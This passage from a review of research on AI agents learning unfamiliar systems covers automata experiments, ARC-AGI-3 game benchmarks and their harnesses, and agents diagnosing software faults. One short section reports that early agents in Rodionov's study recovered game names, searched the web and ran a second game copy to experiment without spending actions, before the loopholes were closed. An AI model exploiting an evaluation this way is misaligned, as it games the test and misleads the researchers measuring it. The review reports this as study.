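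The exploration records are more informative than the scores. People reset every world at least once, while Claude never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. Warrier and colleagues measured the overlap between the actions before and after a reset, on a scale where 1 means the same sequence recurs in full. The average was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models.

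Repeating a sequence with one change is a good way to find out what that change does. If someone presses 1, 3 on the lock, resets it, and gets a different result from 1, 1, 3, they learn that the second press of button 1 matters. If the second sequence were 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, the different result could have several causes. Warrier and colleagues say they haven't shown that resets caused people's better scores. They also report that people made more use of waiting, but this is weaker evidence, since the human version ran in real time and recorded a wait whenever a person did nothing.

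In the task with the hidden frame, the models also often kept to a rule they had formed while exploring, even after recognising that new observations contradicted it. Some students in Klahr and Dunbar's experiment similarly kept a hypothesis about the robot's key after their own program had refuted it.

### Checking before acting

A correct model can also go out of date. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, studied simulated worlds that change while the agent works. Their agent, which ran on the small model GPT-4o mini, kept a list of beliefs, such as where an object is or whether a tool is available. At each step it could either act or spend the step checking one belief, which revealed the true value. A formula determined which belief to check:

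priority = importance to the task + relevance to the next action + time since the last check + the agent's stated uncertainty.

Each term runs from 0 to 1. If the highest priority passed a threshold, the agent checked that belief and then revised its plan.

In a world of tools that depend on one another, 43% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31% for an agent that checked at regular intervals. In spatial worlds, where things change independently of the agent, the figures were 34% and 30%. Song and Cai's spatial results don't support their claim that checking beats not checking at all. In the one comparison they report, agents that never checked ended with 39% of their beliefs correct. One of the other policies scored differently in different comparisons, so the 39% may not be directly comparable with the 34%.

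The agent's stated uncertainty was a poor guide to which beliefs were wrong. When Song and Cai removed it from the formula, correct beliefs in the world of tools rose from 43% to 49%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%, probably because the agent spent more of its steps on checking. An agent that checks only what it is unsure about will never correct a mistake it is confident in. Besnard's expert troubleshooters had similar difficulty with faults that looked familiar. Because a formula chose the checks, this study provides little evidence of how well a language model would choose them itself.

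### Which step fails

Agents in these experiments are most consistently weak at forming hypotheses that fit the evidence. GPT-4o stopped learning from observations that were chosen for it. Liu and colleagues' models proposed expressions that contradicted their own prompts, and Menaged and colleagues' agents submitted machines that earlier answers had already ruled out. Code can largely remove this weakness, because a program can check a hypothesis against the entire record. The high scores in Model Auditor suggest that strong models with tools now often run such checks, at least for small machines.

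Choosing queries is the main failure in the weaker models, and Warrier and colleagues' records suggest that the 2025 models seldom set up controlled comparisons. But this step is hard to separate from the previous one. A query is useful when the remaining hypotheses predict different results, so an agent that has settled on one hypothesis has no basis for choosing a query. A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would let the model propose several hypotheses and have a program pick the query that best separates them. If the model then succeeded much more often than when it chose its own queries, its weakness would be in choosing queries.

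Agents seldom had trouble keeping evidence, mainly because the harness usually kept it for them, but it becomes a problem when the harness replaces the record with a summary. In another of Li and colleagues' games, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent that rewrites its own instructions added a rule to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. With Kimi K3, keeping the full record gave better overall results than the methods that extract rules or lessons from it. With Claude Opus 5, however, the instruction-rewriting method scored slightly higher than keeping the full record.

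## Agents in unfamiliar games without instructions

In the automata tests, agents knew what kind of machine they were facing and what would count as an answer. Players aren't told either of these in ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 video games from the ARC Prize Foundation. They must find out what the controls do, how objects on the screen interact and what the goal is, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. The best language models scored under 1% when the foundation released the games in March 2026, but by November one had scored 100%. Researchers can replay many of these runs move by move, often alongside the model's reasoning, so the runs are the fullest record of agents encountering unfamiliar systems.

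### The games and the score

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Players have up to five keys and an undo action, and in some games they can also click on a cell. The screen changes only when they act. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures and tried to avoid resembling existing games, so that players could rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later ones add new mechanics and combine them with the old ones. In the game LS20, for example, the player must reach a goal that opens only when a key shown in the corner matches it in shape, colour and orientation. The player changes the key by stepping on certain floor tiles.

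Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The human baseline *h* for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent that completes the level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², capped at 115%. An agent that needs ten times the baseline therefore scores 1%, and one that doesn't complete the level scores nothing. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on.

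Suppose an agent completes the first three levels of a six-level game. It matches the baseline on levels 1 and 3, but takes 40 actions on level 2, where the baseline is 20. Its level scores are 1, (20/40)² = 0.25 and 1, so its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 4.5 / 21 ≈ 21%.

The overall score is the average over all the games in a set. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for its competition. In its standard harness, the model sees the game and a short prompt to win, and has no tools. A score means little unless the game set and harness are also reported.

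### What the models got wrong in May

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes an audit of 160 recorded runs from May 2026. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18% on the semi-private games in the standard harness. The auditors wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

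Most often, the models learned what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In cd82, the player copies a target picture by turning a container and dipping it in paint. By step 4, Opus 4.7 knew which key turned the container, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply the paint. It never combined the two actions into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it, and it scored zero.

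The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated LS20 as Breakout, and cd82 as a game about falling sand or flooding areas with colour. The agent based a whole theory of the game on a slight visual resemblance, then wasted actions on things that mattered only in the familiar game.

A model could complete a level without understanding it. In ka59, the player has to get pieces into matching sockets. Opus 4.7 completed level 1 in 37 actions while falsely believing that a click teleported the active character, because acting on that belief was enough to complete the level. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing pieces. There, Opus 4.7 turned its mistake into a firmer rule, that clicking each target fills it, and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game.

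When they failed, Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often stated the right idea among several others and did not commit to it. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is less direct because its reasoning isn't visible in the standard harness. The auditors instead used a mode that asked it to describe its thinking, which could have changed how it played.

A failed run is also weaker evidence than it seems that a model doesn't understand a game. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) studied a much smaller open model, a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They restored each of four failed runs to a chosen moment, with the same board and conversation, and let the model continue from there ten times. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations without any help. Someone who read only the four original traces might have concluded that the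 model could not work out these levels.

### A harness that discarded the reasoning

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) instead attributes its models' low scores to the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A model can't distinguish two histories that differ only in the part it can no longer see, however capable it is.

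OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than it looked, and it did not report the effect of each setting separately. But ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests. Since September, ARC Prize has also reported scores for a "provider adapter" harness, which keeps the reasoning and uses compaction but gives the model no help with the games.

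The table shows scores on the semi-private games, mostly as Lehmann and colleagues compiled them from ARC Prize's leaderboard.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
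| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% is ARC Prize's figure, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It doesn't name the harness, but these are probably provider-adapter scores, since Fable 5.2 scored much lower in the standard harness. Only a few developers' models have scored this high. On the same list, xAI's Grok 4.7, from September, scored 10.05%, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%.

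The harness therefore explains a large part, but not all, of the early failures. The best score in the standard harness, which still discards the reasoning, rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months. Models evidently became better at working out the games, or at writing down what they would need later.

GPT-6 Astra's scores at different reasoning settings support the idea that memory was the problem. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 17.5% in the standard harness at the low setting but 35.2% with reasoning turned off. Perhaps a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

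### Astra's notation and tools

In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra has to choose what to write down for later turns. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for each game. In s5i5, where the player clicks controls to rotate parts and change their lengths, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 are the colours of two parts. Another line mapped each operation to the position of its control, such as "rotate=(49,18)". In wa30, the note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the turn number, the player's position, whether the player was carrying anything, and the direction the player was facing.

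These notes separate the variables that make up the game's state from the actions that change it, as a world model must. The network must still do much of the prediction, working out from a line of shorthand what the board will look like after the next move. But the notes are better evidence of a model than a description written after the game would be, because the agent relies on them to keep playing.

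ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the agent write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra built a simulator without being told to. It began with a program for finding routes, added a second when it discovered combat and a third when it met moving patrols, and wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened.

Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, with the provider adapter at its highest reasoning setting. ARC Prize had expected that machines able to finish the games would still need more exploration than people.

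### Accurate simulators and better play

Lehmann and colleagues tested whether agents play better when they write an executable model of the game. In their system, Tycho, the model is a Python program that sets up a level's starting state, updates it after each action, draws the resulting grid, and determines whether the level is won, lost or still in progress. The harness can check the program by replaying recorded moves in it, and can search it for a winning sequence of actions.

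Claude Opus 4.8 played the 25 public games under four policies. Under one, the agent had no such program but could still keep notes, run Python and search the full record of its play. Under another, it wrote the program itself. Under a third, it could ask a second agent, the builder, to write the program. Under the last, the harness called the builder automatically whenever the program failed a check.

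| Policy (Opus 4.8, Tycho harness) | Score | Levels completed, of 183 | Next grid predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No executable model | 79.07 | 157 | – |
| Player writes the model | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% |
| Player can call the builder | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% |
| Automatic repair | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate simulators but scored below the two policies with inaccurate ones. This doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. A prediction counted as correct only if every cell that the program claimed to know was right, so a program that misdrew a counter at the edge of the screen could fail every time and still be useful. Automatic repair also called the builder 1,192 times, compared with 147 under the policy that let the player decide, and five of its games ended because they reached the limit on language model calls. The researchers ran each policy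 only once. When they resampled the games, calling the builder still beat having no executable model, but the differences among the three policies with a model did not hold up.

More tellingly, the agents made little use of their simulators. When the player wrote the model or could call the builder, less than 1% of its actions matched a plan that the harness had found by searching the program. With automatic repair, the share was about 6%. These figures are minimums and leave out search programs that the agents wrote themselves. Still, if an agent's program is usually wrong and its plans rarely come from that program, it must be choosing most of its moves some other way.

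In sk48, the agent used a correct model of the mechanics to pursue the wrong goal. The builder wrote a simulator of a gripper and some blocks that reproduced every move the agent had made. But the agent had not completed a level, so the record contained no example of a win. The agent guessed from the pictures at the edge of the screen that it had to line up the colours horizontally, then that it had to stack them vertically, and then tried several variations. The simulator found a way to reach each arrangement and the agent carried out the long plans, but after 314 actions it had not completed any level. Under automatic repair, the agent completed all eight levels of the same game.

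Simulators helped in other cases. In cd82, the painting game that Opus 4.7 had failed at, Opus 4.8's program reproduced all 38 moves from earlier levels that it was checked against. The program then found a 13-action solution to the next level, which the agent carried out correctly at the first attempt.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which could call the builder, used its program in ka59 to discover that it had a rule wrong. A late level contains pistons on the ceiling and the floor. In the program, all pistons extended downwards, and a search of all 6,888 reachable states found no way to win. The agent then considered that a piston might extend away from the surface it is attached to. The first move of its new plan also tested this idea by revealing which edge of each piston was coloured, and the colours appeared where the agent had predicted. The agent noted that this settled the direction, but that it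 was still guessing that a piston could carry a piece upwards. The twelfth move confirmed the guess, and the agent finished in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

Opus 4.7 did not reason this way when it played the same game in May. An agent can reason from an explicit rule to a contradiction before taking any actions to test it, but it could only find out that "click each target to fill it" was wrong by trying it on the board.

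### Programs, prose and checks

Tycho's policies differ in several ways at once. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models…?*, separated some of these differences. All his agents could run code, but the simplest version only had to keep a prose description of the game. He then added, in turn, a requirement to maintain an executable model, regular prompts to simplify it, and tools and instructions for checking that it reproduced every recorded grid exactly. The table gives average scores on the public games.

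| Model and reasoning setting | Prose | Executable model | With simplification | With checks as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Maintaining a program made GPT-5.5 worse at both settings, probably because it took effort away from playing. The version with checks always scored highest, though sometimes by only a point or two, and it used roughly two to three times as many tokens as the prose version. A better model at a higher setting often made more difference than any of these additions. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the prose version completed all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baselines. The prose version scored 95.97, and the version with checks scored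 98.77.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit. Its harness replays the whole history in the agent's program, uses the program to search for plans, and carries out each plan one action at a time, stopping as soon as a prediction is wrong. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games with this harness, compared with 58.7% in Claude Code, a general programming harness. The researchers then removed one part of the harness at a time, using Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took humans the most actions.

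| Version of the harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without replaying the history | 62.3% |
| Without planning in the program | 59.2% |
| Prose in place of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

The recordings show how replaying the history and stopping at wrong predictions each help. In the game AR25, an agent that did not replay the history changed its program to fit the current level, and the share of its whole history that the program explained fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. In LS20, an agent that did not stop at wrong predictions treated refuelling stations as reusable. It continued for 42 actions after the first sign that they were not, then returned to a spent station and ran out of energy.

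The two studies seem to differ on whether a program is better than prose, but their prose agents may not be comparable. Zeng and colleagues' prose agent presumably also lost the tools for checking and planning, which need a program to run, while Rodionov's could still write a short script whenever it needed one. An unchecked program showed little benefit in either study. Rodionov's executable version did no better overall than prose, and Schema scored six points below its own prose version when it did not stop at wrong predictions, though with only ten games that gap could be chance.

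A program that passes a replay can still accept moves that the game would never produce. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports a test for this. Its agent, running on Claude Opus 5, learned rules for all 25 public games. The researchers then altered the game ft09 so that each click changed 110 or 146 cells instead of 38, and the learned rules rejected the altered moves.

Written rules can also outlast the conversation in which the agent learned them. Zeng and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra explore MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms. Around action 2,600, the agent learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had compacted the conversation at least 20 times, the agent entered a new ice maze. It added the layout to its program and planned a 38-action route, and every step matched the prediction. An agent that relied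 on similar rooms could not have planned that route in advance, because one wrong stopping point would have taken it off the route.

### Simulators that agents leave unused

In November, Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison with newer models, a revised harness and three runs of each policy. The agents completed 1,196 of the 1,200 games. Every combination of model and policy averaged at least 98.68 on the public set, so the number of actions became the more useful measure. The human baselines total 17,135 actions, and the shortest known solutions total 5,499.

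| Model (Tycho harness) | Score, no executable model | Actions, no executable model | Actions, player writes | Actions, player can call builder | Actions, automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 99.03 | 7,047 | 6,623 | 6,531 | 6,516 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00 | 7,014 | 6,763 | 6,449 | 6,277 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.89 | 8,301 | 8,092 | 8,247 | 7,050 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.80 | 7,306 | 7,234 | 7,177 | 6,791 |

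In a comparison of different policies on the same games, the GPT-6.2 models used 2% to 6% fewer actions with an executable model than without one. The Claude models hardly ever built one unless the harness set it up. In twelve runs through all the games, they called the builder once and never edited the program with the tools provided. With automatic repair, Fable 5.2 used about 14% fewer actions than without an executable model, and Opus 5.5 used about 6% fewer, at roughly three times the cost.

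Agents may also ignore a ready-made simulator. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested nine older models that take images as input, including GPT-5 and Llama 4. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Before acting, an agent could try a move in an exact copy of the environment. Some models used this option in fewer than 1% of cases. Larger GPT models asked for simulations less often than smaller ones, and the agents misused about 15% of the predictions they received. Most models outside the GPT-5 family did slightly worse on average when the simulator was available. The agents had trouble deciding when to simulate and how to use the result. Inaccurate predictions can't explain the worse performance, because the copy was exact.

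The Claude models in Tycho did not have this trouble once they had a simulator. With automatic repair, 42% of Fable 5.2's actions and 65% of Opus 5.5's matched a plan from the program. The models did not decide to build a simulator themselves, which may have been sensible because their scores were already close to 100. The human technicians who measured instead of reasoning had similar reasons to avoid extra work.

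### What success without a written model implies

An agent that completes nearly every level in less than half the number of actions humans take is not succeeding by trial and error. The designers rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones in new arrangements, so the agent must carry over some knowledge of how the game works. When it has no executable model, that knowledge could be in its notes, its reasoning, scripts it writes and discards, or the network's activations.

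"No executable model" in Tycho therefore means that the agent maintained no simulator, though it may still have written an account of the game. The better test is the strongest performance, GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with the provider adapter, where the harness supplies no code tools. The model of the game must then be in the reasoning or the activations. This result is also the hardest for researchers to examine, because OpenAI does not show the reasoning to outsiders and nobody has published probes of the activations during these games.

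It also doesn't follow that the agent has a complete model. Each level has one goal, and a player needs to predict only what matters for reaching it. In tu93, one of Opus 4.8's programs left the remaining-moves display blank and reduced the maze to a 9-by-13 map of rooms, yet it found a working 13-action route. The theorems that let us infer a full model from performance apply when an agent does well at many different goals in the same system, and the games test only a handful.

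Aioanei and colleagues compared how people and their small model played LS20, a game in which a player can reach the goal with a wrong idea of the rules. In one run, the model stepped on the tile that turns the key, saw a flash, and concluded that it had collected the tile. It then walked to the goal, which opened. The goal would have opened under either explanation, so the model could not tell from winning which was right. It later corrected its mistake.

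In 9 of 18 recorded human games, the player turned the key again before entering the goal, a seemingly wasteful move that undid the match but gave another look at what the tile does. The model did this in one of four comparable runs. The researchers suggest that people have a drive to understand, but acknowledge that they can't determine motive from the recordings and that some players may have stepped on the tile by mistake.

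The model also didn't always use a mechanic it knew about. In all four published runs, it named the new tile that changes the key's colour at the start of level 3, but in three of them it walked to the goal with the wrong key colour and lost a life. All seven people whose recordings the researchers replayed stepped on the colour tile before the turning tile.

Telling the model to be more careful did not help. After it misread a printed pattern as a match in the game FT09, the researchers sampled new replies from that point. With a note stating the correct fact, 11 of 16 replies took the right next step. With general advice to check, only one did, which was no better than with no advice. The researchers also trained the model to test its rules more often. It did, but it completed fewer new levels in the same time. A check is useful only if its result could distinguish between two explanations,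 and the model seems to have had trouble choosing such checks.

### Public games, hidden games and the harness's share

Most of the detailed studies used the 25 public games, which the foundation made easier than the others and calls unsuitable for measuring progress. Models released after March may have seen these games, or discussions of them, in training. Google's Gemini 3 appears to have learned about an earlier ARC benchmark in training, because it used that benchmark's numbering of colours while solving one of the puzzles, though nothing in its prompt had mentioned the numbering.

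Agents can also get information during a run. In early versions of Rodionov's system, an agent could recover a game's real name, search the web, or start a second copy of the game and experiment there without using up actions. He discarded those results and closed the loopholes. His agents in the later study did not see the name of the game or the benchmark, though a model might still recognise a game from its appearance.

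Newly written games can help estimate the effect of exposure. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the 25 new games described in *Continual-ARC* (2026), and the researchers selected them to be about as hard for the model Kimi as the public games. GLM-5.3 Flash, which was not used in the selection, completed 43% of the levels in the new games and 40% in the public games. This suggests the public games had not become unusually easy for it. But this is only one model, and no person has played the new games, so their difficulty for people is unknown.

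GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is stronger evidence because it comes from the semi-private games. ARC Prize accepts a small risk that these games leak, because testing a model requires sending them to the company's servers. But if Astra had merely memorized the solutions, its score should not have fallen 30 points when it lost its reasoning between moves. It may still have trained on many similar games, which would make it better at exploring and guessing likely rules without giving it the rules of any particular game.

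How much the harness contributes varies from study to study. On the public games, Opus 4.8 scored 4.79 in the standard harness, about 45 in Claude Code, 79.07 in Tycho without an executable model, and 88.49 in Tycho when it could call the builder. The settings differed, so the gains are approximate, but most of the improvement came from lasting records and the ability to run code, and only about nine points came from the simulator and its builder. Tycho's harness also includes some human knowledge about the benchmark, such as how levels and resets work and that cells at the edge of the screen may show a timer or remaining lives, so its agents had less to discover than a person playing for the first time.

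Such help may not carry over to other games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. One of these harnesses raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, but left it at 0% on BP35. The provider adapter contains nothing specific to the games, so its results are the best evidence of what the models can work out on their own.

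Explicit rules still suit these games better than they suit most real systems. The games have fixed goals and a limited set of actions, and the same move in the same state always has the same result. A short program can therefore reproduce a game exactly, and a single wrong prediction proves that a rule needs changing.

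## Agents diagnosing and rebuilding real software

Live software is much harder to predict than these games. The same request to an online application can succeed one minute and fail the next, depending on what thousands of other users are doing, and nobody has a complete description of its rules. An agent looking for a fault in such an application is in nearly the same position as the technicians in the troubleshooting studies, and one that has to rebuild a program without seeing its code does roughly what reverse engineers do.

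### Finding the cause of a failure

A large online application usually consists of dozens of small programs (services) that call one another over a network. When one breaks, the services that depend on it slow down or fail too, so the first alarm may come from a service several calls away from the fault. To find the original fault, or root cause, engineers use logs (messages that services write as they run), metrics (measurements such as memory use over time) and traces (records of a single request's path through the services).

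Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) tests whether language models can diagnose software failures, using 335 failures from three companies' systems and over 68 GB of records. An answer counts only if every part of it is right. The best agent in January 2025 ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 11.34% of the cases. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* leaderboard now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. Some systems also start with diagnostic knowledge. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), the strongest earlier system, RCAFlow, used a knowledge base built from a file of diagnostic rules that comes with the benchmark's own agent.

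Scores on the newer tests depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 frontier models on 500 cases. On average, the models named exactly the right set of root causes in 20.7% of cases, but at least one correct service in 76.0%. In *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026), agents diagnose failures in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Frontier models scored below 50% on it in May. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) required only the name of one faulty service, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a correct one in 90.0% of cases. All these models are at least six months old, and the best current ones would probably do better.

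### Right service, incomplete path

Lu and colleagues used 500 faults that researchers had deliberately introduced into Train Ticket, an open-source booking application. They worked out how each fault had spread from service to service, and had the agents report both the faulty service and the path the fault took.

They scored the services and the links between them separately. Suppose a slow database delays the orders service, which in turn delays the checkout page, and an agent reports that the database delayed both directly. The agent scores 1 for services because it named all three. It scores 0.5 for links because only one of the two it reported is right, and it missed one of the two real links. The table gives these path scores for the cases in which the agent named a correct service. It also gives the agent's accuracy for faults two and five links from the alarm.

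| Framework and model | Accuracy | Services on the path | Links on the path | Accuracy, two links away | Accuracy, five links away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen3.5 | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 | 53.3% | 42.9% |
| TaskWeaver, Qwen3.5 | 65.2% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5 | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 89.5% | 57.1% |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen3.5 | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 | 85.5% | 57.1% |
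| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 88.2% | 85.7% |

Replacing Qwen with Sonnet raised accuracy by almost 11 points but left both path scores nearly unchanged. Sonnet's advantage was about 3 points for faults two links away and about 29 points for faults five links away, although the percentages suggest that only 21 faults were five links away. The five frameworks designed for root cause analysis, including mABC, did worse than the general-purpose ones. Lu and colleagues think this is because their rigid designs limit how far an agent can follow up on what it finds. For example, one framework fixes its hypotheses at the start and allows only three rounds of retrieval.

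Fang and colleagues also found that agents sometimes identified a correct service without a verified path connecting it to the symptom. In their tests, agents gave both a correct service and a verified path in 61.5% of cases, while about a fifth of the correct identifications lacked such a path. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes three investigations in which the agent named both the faulty component and the cause but scored zero for the evidence it had collected.

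An agent that left a path off its map may still have traced the fault to its source, because a fault can spread along several routes and the agent needs to follow only one. It also drew the map after the investigation, perhaps carelessly. But an agent could also find the right service by choosing the one with the most dramatic errors, or one of a kind that often fails. A correct answer alone is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood how the application's parts depend on one another.

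### Why diagnoses go wrong

In one recorded failure, an agent reached the faulty service between steps 37 and 40 but never looked at its metrics. It then went back to the service that had triggered the alarm and reported it as the cause. In another case, a disk fault on a storage machine slowed the services that relied on it. The agent blamed an advertising service whose readings are always erratic, and never examined the storage machines.

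Lu and colleagues classified the errors in all 154 wrong diagnoses that ThinkDepth.ai made with the two models. A diagnosis could contain several errors, and the table lists some of the most relevant.

| Error | Sonnet 4.6 (50 failures) | Qwen3.5 (104 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed that a fault spread between two services without testing the link | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Did not check the resources of a specific suspect, such as its memory | 34.0% | 63.5% |
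| Treated the most conspicuous anomaly as the cause | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Treated silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Misread which side of a call a measurement described | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |

Only the third error is clearly a case of mistaking a symptom for the cause. An agent may know that two services are connected but blame the wrong one because it misreads which side of a call a measurement describes. Qwen's failures more often involved evidence it never collected, and it tended to repeat the same shallow searches. Sonnet examined the resources of specific components in 82.8% of its runs, compared with 16.6% for Qwen. This difference is similar to the one between the Air Force's expert and novice technicians.

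People who know the true cause can easily find mistakes in a failed investigation, so the list alone does not show that these errors led to the wrong answers. Lu and colleagues tested this by adding instructions and tools that gave agents an overview of the data before their first query and made them check their conclusions against the evidence before answering. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 points in all 14 combinations of benchmark, framework and model, so at least some of the failures came from poor investigation. But on the benchmark where the researchers counted errors again, agents misread the meaning of measurements about as often as before (13.6% of runs, compared with 11.8%).

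Agents can still make mistakes even when they are given a correct description of the system's structure. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) gave six open models a list of alerts and access to a ready-made graph of the system's parts and dependencies, so the models did not have to discover the structure or search through raw data. Across 48,000 runs, the study still identified 16 common kinds of reasoning failure, and models that fixed on an early suspect or stopped making progress were more likely to be wrong. *Cloud-OpsBench* describes agents that confirmed the connections between services were normal but did not go on to check the next possibility, the gateway that routes requests.

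### A program that waited for itself

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes how Claude Code handled eight database incidents in a company's system for sending marketing messages. Pinto worked for the company and directed the agent. About 79% of the agent's model calls went to an open DeepSeek model and 17% to Claude Opus. The agent could read all the code but had limited access to the live system.

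Two of the incidents belong to the same chain of events. The first began when the operating system repeatedly shut down part of the application for running out of memory.

| What the agent did | Result | Symptom or structure? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled the memory limit and allowed more processing power | The shutdowns stopped, but a step that saved a summary kept timing out while waiting for a database lock | Symptom. More memory is the standard remedy, and the program still loaded a whole audience at once |
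| Saved the job's status earlier, so that the database would release the lock sooner | The timeouts continued, with 12 in six minutes | Mostly symptom. Releasing a lock sooner is a common remedy for such timeouts |
| Read the new logs and concluded that its fix had failed | It looked for another cause | Neither. This was a check on the result |
| Removed the operation that took the lock, on its third attempt | The timeouts stopped | Structure. It had to know which two steps needed the same data |

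The job was blocking itself. One step changed a database row, which locked the row until the job ended. The next step needed the same row but used a separate session, so it waited for the lock, which the job would not release until that step finished. An agent could find this only by tracing both steps through the code, as in a topographic search. The agent's first two fixes were closer to symptomatic search. This classification relies on Pinto's account of the fixes, though, and the agent may have considered the structure earlier without finding the right explanation.

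The next incident is harder to classify. The command for releasing a different lock was failing, but the program didn't check whether it had worked. The agent first thought of adding this check, which would have revealed the failure without preventing it. Then it noticed that the program ended its database transaction too early. The application used PgBouncer, which shares a small number of database connections among many programs. After a transaction ends, PgBouncer can give the program a different connection, but only the connection that took the lock can release it. Keeping the transaction open solved the problem.

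This looks like reasoning from structure, and the agent found the decisive line by reading the code. But PgBouncer's conflict with this kind of lock is well known, so a model that had read about it could have recognised the problem as soon as it saw that the transaction ended early. The model is unlikely to have memorised the company's private code, but that code was built from common components whose faults are widely discussed.

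Five of the eight incidents depended on several processes running at once, and in all five the agent's first explanation or fix was wrong. Pinto blames limited access more than poor reasoning. To find out which locks were in use, the agent had to write a query and wait for a person to run it, and by then the lock might be gone. Rasmussen's technicians, by contrast, could compare a reading with its normal value in seconds. The agent could read code easily but was slow to get measurements, so it often tested an explanation by releasing a fix and watching what happened.

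That argument is plausible, but the five incidents aren't enough to settle it. In four of them, the agent also made a reasoning error, and nobody repeated the incidents with better access. A different model might have made fewer wrong guesses from the same evidence.

### Comparisons with engineers

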